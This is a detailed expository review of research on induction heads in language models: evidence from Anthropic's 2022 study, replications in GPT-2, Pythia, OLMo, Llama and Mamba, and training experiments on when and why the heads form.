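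The total could also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. As training lowers the loss at the 50th token, a model must find new ways to keep its loss at the 500th token 0.4 nats lower. Induction heads might supply most of that difference just after the phase change and much less of it 100 billion tokens later. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider their case stronger for models that have just gone through the phase change than for fully trained models, which are the ones people use.

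### Heads that translate and match patterns

The team searched the 13-billion-parameter model for examples of the looser matching and copying that the majority claim requires. They describe three heads that pass the test on random tokens.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | What it does in meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names, phrases and whole sentences |
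| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Finds the next word in a version of the sentence in another language |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Finds earlier lines that belong to the same category |

The team gave the translation head the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, French and German. As the model works through a translation, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to what should come next. Word order and the number of tokens differ between the languages, so the head has to jump forwards and backwards instead of moving along one token at a time. It doesn't always raise the probability of the correct translation directly, and the team guesses that later layers process its output further. Its copying score is only weakly positive, which fits this behavior. The head meets the 2022 definition of an induction head, but it is much stronger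 at matching than at copying.

To study the pattern-matching head, the team made up a text in which each line contains two words and a label. A month and an animal get 0 (as in "April fish: 0"), a month and a fruit get 1, a colour and an animal get 2, and a colour and a fruit get 3. The literal induction rule is useless here because a colon precedes every label. The head can find a relevant line only if earlier layers have supplied information about the categories of the two words before the colon.

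On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons goes to the correct positions. Spreading attention evenly over the earlier labels would put only about 25% on the correct ones. The head can often ignore a line that shares a word with the current one but belongs to another category. At "January bird", for example, it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird".

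Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why the same heads also copy random tokens. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, much as copying an English sentence is a trivial translation from English into English. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it uses token embeddings directly, and match more abstractly when it uses the output of earlier layers, such as a representation shared by an English word and its French equivalent.

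In the AXRP interview, Nanda gave a reason to expect models of any size to reuse this operation. To learn that names are relevant to one another, a model can map 100 names to one feature meaning "is a name" and then detect matches. This is much more efficient than learning each of the nearly 10,000 ordered pairs separately. An induction head already detects matches, so it needs only more abstract features to compare.

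This makes it plausible that induction heads in large models do much more than copy. But these are three examples out of 1,600 heads, and according to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah, who mentored the project, both found the heads and designed the task with months and fruits. The examples, which the team calls anecdotal, don't show how common such heads are or how much of the 0.4 nats comes from them.

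### The grades and the extrapolation

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, and large models. They rated the evidence that induction heads produce some in-context learning "strong, causal" in both kinds of small model and "medium, correlational and mechanistic" in large ones. They rated the evidence that the heads produce most in-context learning "strong, causal" in small attention-only models, "medium, causal" in small models with MLPs, and "medium, correlational" in large models.

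The grades for large models come from six arguments:

| Argument | Evidence that the heads produce some | Evidence that they produce most |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The heads form when in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both together | Weak, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | None | None |
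| 4. Some induction heads do more than copy | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| 5. The mechanism should help with in-context learning | Medium, mechanistic | None |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | Analogy | Analogy |

For the majority claim in large models, the team graded only the first argument, the coincidence in training, above "weak". In large models, that argument depends on one or two checkpoints near the phase change. The team gave it the same grade at every model size, which seems generous for large models given how few checkpoints they report.

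The gap in the third row is due to the compute that ablations require. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models, testing each one on 10,000 examples. They estimate that the compute for a full set grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large would need about 10,000 times as much. Ablating only the highest-scoring heads at the final checkpoint would have taken far less compute, but they report no such test.

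Argument 6 is the extrapolation from small models to large ones. Models of all sizes with more than one layer go through a phase change in which the token-loss difference rises, with similar starting and ending levels across models. They all form induction heads, and their predictions follow similar paths during training. The team asks at what size the change would happen if large models relied on a different mechanism, and why none of the measurements would show it.

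Nanda said on AXRP that Argument 6 was "kind of cheating". The argument is that the first five arguments are stronger for small models than for large ones but obviously generalise. He thought this was correct but did not deserve its own number. Writing it out is still useful, because the majority claim depends on the assumption it contains. The other arguments can establish that induction heads dominate in small models, but without Argument 6 there is little reason to think the same of large ones.

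The measurements are also less uniform than one would expect from the argument. In small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, while in small models with MLPs and five or six layers, more of them form in the second-to-last layer. In the full-scale models, which have 24 and 40 layers, most are in the first half of the layers. Induction heads are also less distinct from other heads in large models. Models with more than 16 layers begin to have a few heads that find the right token and then make it less likely, which Nanda calls anti-induction heads. These differences do not refute the extrapolation, but they are signs of change with model size.

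In the alternative that Olsson and colleagues find most compelling, the phase change is the point at which a model learns to compose heads in general, and other kinds of composed head could form alongside induction heads. Small models may have little room for these other heads. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads in different layers, while the 40-layer model has about 1.25 million. Above some size, the other composed heads could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

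This hypothesis predicts the same curves, because prefix-matching scores and the token-loss difference would still jump together when the model became able to compose heads. The constant 0.4 nats counts somewhat against it, since one might expect a model with many additional mechanisms to gain more from context. But large models may need those mechanisms just to gain the same 0.4 nats from a lower starting loss. In small models, ablation can separate induction heads from whatever formed alongside them. The 2022 data don't include ablations of the full-scale models, so they can't settle the question there.

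### Whether anyone predicted the phase change

The paper on two-layer models came out eleven weeks before the paper on large ones, but the two papers don't support the idea that Anthropic worked out the mechanism in small models, predicted that large models would have it too, and then confirmed the prediction.

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues already wrote that "large models form many induction heads", and that these depend on K-composition with a previous-token head. They said these heads seemed to be a "central driver" of in-context learning in models of any size, a much bolder claim than the "at least partially relevant" in their introduction. They illustrated the mechanism with an example from a larger model and noted that experiments on large models had informed their framework, so the team had examined large models before publishing the two-layer analysis.

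According to the 2022 paper's statement of contributions, Olah first noticed the phase change as a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model and connected it to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then led the collection and analysis of the data. The 2021 paper also credits Olah with discovering induction heads, and videos that Anthropic released with that paper already discussed the bump. Neither paper records anyone predicting, before looking, that larger models would go through the same change at a similar point in training.

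The analysis of the weights could not have produced such a prediction either. It explains how a trained two-layer model completes a repeated pair of tokens, but not how many billions of tokens a model needs before it learns to do so, or whether it learns gradually or suddenly. The timing claim is based on a pattern researchers observed across models, and in that respect it is more like a scaling law than a deduction from a mechanism.

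The team found a pattern in one model and then checked for it in others. This is a real test, because any of the six full-scale models could have lacked induction heads or formed them late. It is weaker than a successful forecast, for which the team would have fixed the measures and the criteria for success in advance. Olsson and colleagues mention many iterations of experiments left out of the paper, and they chose the boundaries of the phase change by looking at where the token-loss difference rose. The six models also share a design and the order of their training data, so their results are not independent confirmations.

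One prediction from the mechanism comes closer to a forecast. If a one-layer model lacks only a record of what came before each token, supplying that record should produce a phase change. Experiments with smeared-key models confirmed this, but the team reports only one- and two-layer versions.

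## Whether the same heads appear in other model families

All six full-scale models in the 2022 study came from Anthropic, so the study could not show whether induction heads were a by-product of the company's design choices or data. Other researchers have since looked for the heads in models from other organisations.

### Presence in openly available models

The earliest check was published with the 2022 paper. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam and one of the outside researchers Olsson and colleagues invited to comment, applied the paper's definition to two families of public models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. Lieberum found "potential induction heads" in both, mostly from the middle layers onward. The examples were head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo 2.7B (32 layers). Lieberum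 gave the models a Harry Potter passage in which the first paragraph appears twice. In the repeat, nearly every token attends to the token that followed it the first time.

The text is ordinary rather than random tokens, but it is hard to see how else a head could follow a whole paragraph token by token. The check does not show which mechanism the head uses, and Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of pointer arithmetic, the alternative to the usual two-head circuit.

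Nanda later ran the random-token test on about 40 open models and published heatmaps of every head's score in *Induction Mosaic*. The models include small ones that Nanda trained for research, so they cover far fewer than 40 independent families.

The number of heads that count as induction heads depends heavily on the cutoff for the prefix-matching score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports scores of at least 0.3 for about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B, or about 30 heads. The highest scores reach 0.98. The larger InternLM2-20B also has high-scoring heads in various layers.

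By contrast, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only seven induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has 1,024 heads. To be counted, a head had to score in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying. This cutoff selects about 51 heads on each score, however low the scores are, and two or three heads would pass both by chance. The count of seven is therefore weaker evidence that induction heads are present than the scores near 1 in Llama-3-8B.

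The heads vary more in depth than in behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt generally found them in early-middle layers, but in OPT-66B the high-scoring heads are in layer 31 and above, according to *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022). *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model with multi-head latent attention, which computes keys and values from one compressed vector per position. All five induction heads it identifies are in layer 12, while the previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 5. The paper suggests that the shared compression makes it efficient for induction heads to share a layer. This hypothesis is based on one model, whose heads were scored on short children's stories instead of random tokens.

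Heads that pass the test can also differ in what they do on other text. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B where the current token had occurred several times with different tokens after it. The induction heads varied in which of these they attended to, and this depended on the context. A random sequence repeated once usually contains only one earlier occurrence of the current token, so it can't reveal such differences.

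### When the heads form

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) follows three models through training. EleutherAI trained Pythia 1B on the Pile dataset, and the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 1B and OLMoE on a different one, DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 MLPs and uses eight for each token, so about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active per token.

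Xu tested up to ten checkpoints per model on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random pair A B among filler and ends with A. A head passes if, at the final A, it attends to B at least 50 times as much as the baseline for other positions, so the test measures matching but not copying.

| Model | Total training tokens | Earliest public checkpoint | Tokens by which about two-thirds of the final induction heads pass | Share of training |
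|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 2 million | 6 billion | 2.0% |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 2 billion | 10 billion | 0.3% |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | 41 billion | 0.8% |

Induction heads form early in all three models, within roughly the first 0.3% to 2% of training. These percentages depend partly on how long each model trained, since 10 billion tokens is 0.3% of OLMo's training but would be over 3% of Pythia's. Token counts allow a better comparison with Anthropic's models, where the heads formed mainly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

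Induction heads appear to form later in these models than the 1 to 3 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues gave for their small models, but gaps between checkpoints explain at least some of the difference. In Pythia 1B, the head that ends up strongest rises from 3.9 times the baseline after 1.1 billion tokens to 172 times after 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint in the main series. In a separate measurement, Xu found a head already at 125 times the baseline after 1,000 training steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia's heads may therefore have started to form between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, which is within Olsson and colleagues' range. OLMoE already has several induction heads at its earliest public checkpoint, which shows only that they formed within its first 20 billion tokens.

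*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) examined 89 checkpoints over 17,600 training steps of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Five induction heads emerged between steps 800 and 1,000, judged by when their outputs began to vary strongly with the text. The previous-token heads emerged over a much longer period, between steps 800 and 4,600. The short window for the induction heads is good evidence from outside Anthropic that such heads can form abruptly.

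The timing also varies between models. If this model went through its 10-billion-token dataset about once, the heads emerged after roughly half a billion tokens, or 5% of training. That is far fewer tokens than in Anthropic's models, but a larger share of training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) proposes a law for when the heads form.

Xu's results support early formation of the heads. Xu did not test the link to the phase change, because the study did not compare the heads' formation with the token-loss difference or look for a bump in the loss curve.

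Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, link induction to the loss in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They replaced every head's attention with a fixed table of how much one kind of token attends to another on average, regardless of the particular text. Early in training, this left the loss unchanged. Around the onset of induction, the loss of the averaged models began to diverge from that of the originals, and the gap then widened. Attention that responds to the particular text therefore starts to matter at about the time induction appears, including in a model nearly as large as the largest in Anthropic's study of induction heads.

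### The same function in different heads

The early heads are not all the ones that a model ends up with. Xu compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end of training, using the Jaccard overlap. This is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The result was 0.33 for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE. Together with the other figures in the paper, these overlaps imply the following counts:

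| Model | Heads that pass both times | Only at formation | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| OLMoE | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Quite different changes can therefore produce the same overlap. OLMo lost no heads, and its overlap is low only because one head became three. In the other two models, some of the strongest heads stopped matching. OLMoE's top two heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times and 1 times.

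With so few heads, one head near the cutoff can change the overlap considerably, but the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cutoff from 30 to 100 times the baseline. Xu also used the same procedure to track heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text. Many heads joined the set and none dropped out, so the method does not always produce turnover.

Xu then ablated the heads that had stopped matching. Pythia's three had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token. Removing them at formation lowered accuracy on the repeated pairs by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end made no clear difference. Two of OLMoE's three had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier A rather than the B after it. Removing one of these at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, although the intact model was right less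 than 5% of the time.

Xu describes the induction circuit as including a step that finds the earlier A. The minimal two-head circuit has no such step, but pointer arithmetic and the fuller circuit Redwood found in its two-layer model both do. OLMoE may therefore use a more elaborate circuit than the minimal one, or a partly different one.

The turnover limits what "the same heads" can mean. Xu's results show that layer and head number do not reliably identify the induction heads even within a single training run. The role persists, but different heads can fill it at different times.

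The turnover does not affect the presence claim, because that claim is about this role. It does complicate the timing claim. These models acquire the function early, but some of the heads that perform it at the end were not yet induction heads then. One of Pythia's three final induction heads did not qualify as one at formation but ended at 113 times the baseline. Ablating heads just after the phase change may therefore reveal little about which heads matter in the finished model.

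In Xu's other paper, the 124-million-parameter model had the same five induction heads before and after training on about half a billion more tokens from a different collection of web text. This suggests that the set of induction heads does not change constantly, but it does not rule out slower change, because both collections were in English and the extra training was short.

The same architecture and data can also lead to different arrangements of heads for one task when training starts from different random weights. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times on simple stories that sometimes contained a "secret code" for the model to recall later. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers barely affected it. In another run, removing either the same four first-layer heads or four heads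 in the last two layers roughly halved accuracy. This is a retrieval task, not the induction test, and a first-layer head cannot carry out the usual induction rule.

### How many heads the function needs

Xu found that 3 to 11 heads carry induction in models with 124 million to about 1 billion active parameters. These were 3 to 6 of 144 heads in the 124-million-parameter model, 11 of 384 in Pythia 410M, 3 of 128 in Pythia 1B, 3 of 256 in OLMo 1B and 4 of 256 in OLMoE. In the three largest models, Xu compared removing these heads with removing eight or nine previous-token heads and with removing random heads from the same layers as the induction heads. The table gives the accuracy on repeated pairs.

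| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The column for previous-token heads matters most for the extrapolation because it tests the mechanism as well as the behaviour. All three models, which have MLPs and come from two organisations, almost completely lose the ability without their previous-token heads. The account from two-layer models predicts this, but ablation alone cannot show that the information passes through the induction heads' keys.

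These numbers are not robust, however. OLMo's 1% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000, and in OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminates most of the accuracy. In another test, on Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3% depending on which of eight random sets of heads was removed. The evidence for OLMoE is stronger on real web text. Where the next token had already appeared, removing its four induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

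The range of 3 to 11 also depends on the cutoff. In OLMo, two heads account for nearly all of the effect, while Pythia 1B keeps some accuracy until Xu removes 11. The models have between 128 and 384 heads in total, so they cannot show whether the number of induction heads stays fixed or rises with the total as models grow. The roughly 30 high-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B suggest some growth, but that count comes from a different test.

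### Induction without attention heads

Testing for the same mechanism is harder in Mamba, which is not a transformer and has no attention heads. Each layer updates a fixed-size state at every token, and a local convolution mixes each position with the few before it. Without attention heads, researchers can't calculate a prefix-matching score in the usual way, so they have to trace how information travels from the first A B to the prediction after the second A.

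*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) examined a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. The researchers ran the model on a text in which token A is followed by token B, and replaced selected internal values with those from a text in which A is followed by a different token. If the replacement lowers the logit for B, the original values carried information about B.

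Replacing the state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. The information about the pair entered that state at the position just after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. At the second A, the model uses A to retrieve B from the state. So the convolution does the job of the previous-token head, and the layer-17 state does the job of the induction head.

One clear difference is that a transformer stores the record that A came before B at B's position, while Mamba stores it one position later. Wang and colleagues call this an "off-by-one" pattern. Mamba could in principle store the record at B, and they don't know why it doesn't.

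They conclude that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm, but they compared the circuits only qualitatively. A match at this level is also not very surprising, because any network that can complete arbitrary repeated pairs must combine A with B, store the result and retrieve B when A returns. The more informative finding is that Mamba does most of the storage in one layer and uses a separate component to join neighbouring tokens.

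Wang and colleagues also compared the models more broadly, using features extracted from each by separately trained networks. They matched each feature in Pythia 160M, a transformer trained on the same dataset as Mamba, with the most correlated Mamba feature. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed.

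The Mamba result fits a suggestion in Lieberum's 2022 comment. Lieberum found that models easily learn induction on artificial data even with a context of only four tokens, and argued that whether they learn it depends mainly on how useful it is for the data. If so, induction should appear in any architecture able to learn it. These architectures would share the function and the broad algorithm, but their components could be completely different. Mamba has no heads, so the presence claim, read literally, is false for it.

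### The largest models measured

Llama3-70B is among the largest models with published measurements and has about five times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2022 study. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculated prefix-matching scores for all its heads using repeated sequences of 50 random tokens. *FlexModel* (2023) describes a search for induction heads in LLaMA-2-70B but shows results only for the 13-billion-parameter version.

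Yang and colleagues gave the model two examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, such as "lamp sky lamp", "fork river fork" and "tree shoe", where the answer is "tree". The literal induction rule cannot solve this, because "tree" has not followed "shoe" earlier in the prompt. The model was right 95% of the time, and the team identified "symbolic induction heads" that predict which role in the pattern comes next.

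If the symbolic heads were ordinary induction heads working on more abstract input, the same heads should score highly on both tests, but the correlation across heads was only 0.13. The symbolic heads were largely the same as the function-vector heads, with a correlation of 0.82. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) draws a related distinction between token induction heads, which copy text verbatim, and concept induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole words. Finding heads that match random tokens in a large model therefore does not show that those heads also do the model's looser pattern completion, even though the three heads in the 2022 paper did both.

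Llama3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, is much smaller than frontier models. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Olsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that frontier models often had "billions or trillions of parameters". A model with one trillion would be about 14 times the size of Llama3-70B. Companies generally do not disclose the sizes of their strongest models today, and outside researchers cannot run the test on closed models because it requires access to the attention weights.

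Researchers have found induction heads in larger models than any in which they have tested when the heads form. A finished model is enough to show that the heads exist, but testing when they formed requires checkpoints from the first few billion tokens of training. Meta released Llama 3 without intermediate checkpoints. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, are unusually well suited to such tests because each has 154 public checkpoints, starting from the untrained network.

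## Training experiments on when and why the heads form

Checkpoints show when induction heads formed in a given model, but not what determined the timing. If the timing depended on model size, there would have been little reason to expect a 13-billion-parameter model to form its heads in the same window of training as a two-layer one. To find the cause, researchers have changed the architecture, training settings or data and checked whether the heads form earlier, later or not at all.

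### Smeared keys

The second argument in the 2022 paper is an experiment of this kind. Olsson and colleagues gave one-layer models the record of previous tokens that they lack by blending each key with the one before it, which they called "smearing":

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the key at position j, α is a number that training adjusts separately for each head, and σ converts α to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 1, the head is ordinary. If it is 0, each position has the key of the token before it. In "the cat sat . the cat", the final "cat" then matches the key at "sat", so a single head can find "sat" and copy it. At 0.5, the first "cat" matches just as well as "sat", so training has to lower the value for the head to work properly.

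The team reasoned that if induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, smearing should produce a phase change in one-layer models. Deeper models might go through the phase change earlier, since they would no longer need a previous-token head. If induction heads were only one of several major contributors, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

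The results fitted the first hypothesis. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the large token-loss difference that they otherwise never reach, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues treat this as evidence that forming the circuit causes the ability to develop, which can't be shown by ablating a finished model. Other researchers have tried the reverse, suppressing copying during training.

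Smearing, however, lets every head match on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could also help heads that use those pairs for something other than induction. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what one-layer models lack than about how much of the gain comes from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence "medium" for small models and "weak" for large ones, where they thought other mechanisms could easily contribute too.

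*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) reports a similar result with a later design that blends values as well as keys. A single layer of this design learned an induction task perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer transformer with twice as many parameters. Induction thus seems to be slow to learn in large part because it requires connecting two heads in different layers.

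### A formula for the time of formation

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider investigated what determines when induction heads form in ordinary transformers. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. The smallest had two layers with eight heads each. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences per weight update) and the context length (the number of tokens per sequence). They also analysed six existing Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

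For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head through training. They fitted three straight lines to this curve, for the initial plateau, the rise and the final plateau. They defined the time of formation as the start of the rise, where the first two lines meet.

Across 35 models, the number of updates before formation was approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

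where B is the batch size, C is the context length and e^13.26 is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, and doubling the context length reduces it by 35%. Each update then uses twice as many tokens, though, so the number of tokens before formation rises by 55% and 30%, respectively.

Model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed. When the researchers added it to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.13. The central estimate implies that a model 100 times as large needs about 1% fewer updates, but the interval extends from 45% fewer to almost 80% more.

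This is the best available explanation for why the timing carried over from small models to large ones. Anthropic's models all had the same context length and started training with the same number of tokens per update. If size has little effect, they should all have formed induction heads at about the same time. Different training settings would therefore have moved the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

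The formula's predictions for the number of tokens correlate with the observed numbers at r = .986. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is U × B × C, so both the predicted and observed numbers include B and C, which varied widely. A stricter test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. The formula still did well in five such tests, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variance.

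There is less evidence for large models. The paper's models range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, which is a factor of about 140, not more than three orders of magnitude as the paper states. Every model above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048. Because these six models share the same settings, they are a good test of whether size matters, but they can't show whether batch size and context length have the same effects in large models as in small ones.

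Two experiments on labelling images suggest that a model's size can affect when it learns to use examples in its context. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer learned to use labelled examples later than a 4-layer one. By contrast, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found that a model learned a task of this kind sooner with all eight of its second-layer heads than with only one. Larger language models usually have more layers and more heads, so the two effects might partly cancel out. Neither experiment used language, and the first measured accuracy rather than the formation of heads.

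### Where the formula is less accurate

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six of the settings three times each, using different random seeds. The table shows their averages, converted from base-10 logarithms, alongside the formula's predictions.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates before formation | Formula's prediction | Tokens before formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
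| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The number of tokens before the heads form varies twentyfold with the training settings, but the standard deviation between seeds is at most about 16%. The low variation between seeds reduces one concern about the 2022 study, which trained each model only once.

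The table also shows that larger batches and longer contexts help less and less. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only 11%, compared with the 35% the formula predicts. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16%, compared with a predicted 40%. This matters for large models, which companies usually train with large batches and long contexts.

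### Applying the formula to Pythia and to the 2022 models

The calculations below use the published formula but are not in the paper. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048,

U = 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390 updates

At about 2.1 million tokens per update, this is 0.8 billion tokens. That is compatible with Xu's separate measurements of Pythia 1B, which suggest that the rise was only beginning at 1.1 billion tokens and was well under way by 2.1 billion. However, it is not an independent prediction, because the formula was derived partly from the Pythia models.

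Xu's 124-million-parameter model is a better test because Aoyama and colleagues did not use it to fit the formula. Its heads emerged between steps 800 and 1,000. If the model had GPT-2's usual context length of 1,024 and went through its dataset about once, the formula predicts that they would emerge after about 750 steps, which is close to the observed range.

The formula does much worse on the 2022 models. They had a context length of 8,192, and Olsson and colleagues report that 2,048 steps used 2.15 billion tokens, which implies a batch size of about 128. The formula then gives

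U = 574,000 / (6.0 × 267) ≈ 360 updates

or about 0.4 billion tokens. That is too early by a factor of almost three compared with the start of the phase change in the small models, at about 1 billion tokens, and almost seven compared with the start of the main window.

The most likely reason is that the context is four times as long as any used to fit the formula. If increasing the context beyond 1,024 tokens doesn't reduce the number of updates at all, a model with a batch size of 128 would need about 970 updates, as in the table. In Anthropic's models, that is 1.0 billion tokens, which matches the start of the phase change in the small models. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the formula may hold only until the benefits of more context level off.

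The two studies also measure different events. The formula gives when the best head's score starts to rise, while the 2022 window covers the whole jump in the token-loss difference, which could come later.

The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, may also have contributed. In Anthropic's small models it rose until 1.5 billion tokens, so if the increase was linear, it would have reached only about a quarter of its full value after 0.4 billion. Aoyama and colleagues raised it over the first 1% of training, or 10 million tokens. Their formula has no term for the learning rate, the vocabulary or the training data, all of which differed.

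This doesn't undermine the finding about size, because the 2022 models largely shared these settings. But it means the formula can't reliably predict when a large model with a long context will form its heads, except perhaps to within a factor of ten.

### How much repetition the text needs

Induction heads form only if the training text makes them useful. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, the heads did not form in models with context lengths of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Over 95% of web text excerpts this short contain no repeated pair of tokens. This fits Lieberum's view that the data matter more than the context length itself.

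To separate the effect of repetition from that of context length, the researchers kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of excerpts that contained a repeated pair. With a larger share, the scores rose more steeply and ended up higher. At a share of 30%, the heads did not form. The point at which the scores began to rise did not change significantly with the share, but the correlation between the two was −0.64, so there may have been an effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

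They then measured repetition more precisely with two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the excerpt.
- Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only two of these repeats, A and E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence.

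The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text, each with a different combination of frequency and reliability. The text was based on how often tokens follow one another in web text, and they imposed the two quantities on the second half of each 64-token sequence. Whether the heads formed depended on a fairly sharp boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

On this line, the fitted model predicts a highest prefix-matching score of 0.5, and below the line the score falls quickly. If 10% of tokens are repeats, reaching the line requires about 37% of those repeats to be followed by the same token as before. If half of all tokens are repeats, about 20% is enough.

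Reliability matters more than frequency in whether the heads form. They form with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the numbers swapped, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because with a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies the token that followed last time is wrong nine times out of ten.

The boundary does not hold for real text, though. In 64-token excerpts of the web text from the main experiments, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, while the boundary requires a reliability of about 0.30. The averages are still slightly below the boundary in 2,048-token excerpts, but models trained on this text formed induction heads at both lengths.

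One likely reason is that the artificial text applies the same repetition rate to every token. In real text, an unusual surname is much more likely than "the" to be followed by the same token each time. An induction head could therefore help predict the token after the surname even if the average reliability is low. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of language is an open question. The boundary shows that both quantities matter, but it can't be used as a threshold for whether a real dataset will produce induction heads.

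Repetition alone was not always enough for the heads to form. In a further experiment with fully artificial text, no head reached a high prefix-matching score if the underlying rule for generating text made each token independent of the one before it, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Some of these models still had heads that raised the probability of the right token, and the researchers suggest there may be another mechanism. Near the boundary, the heads formed only if the text also had groups of similar tokens and, like natural language, a few very common tokens along with many rare ones.

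Induction heads don't seem to need any special piece of text to form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to the heads and found that these samples were spread evenly over training. Inserting influential samples from earlier or later stages into the window where the heads form promoted the heads more than inserting random samples did. The heads also kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. This makes it less likely that an unusual stretch of training text caused the phase change in the 2022 models.

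### Why the heads form suddenly

The heads form suddenly, even when useful repetition is present throughout training. The usual explanation is that each part of the circuit is of little use without the others.

Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers to label images. Each sequence contained two labeled images, followed by a third image of the same kind as one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. It soon reached 50% accuracy by picking one of the two labels in the context, and stayed there for a long time. Then its accuracy rose rapidly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

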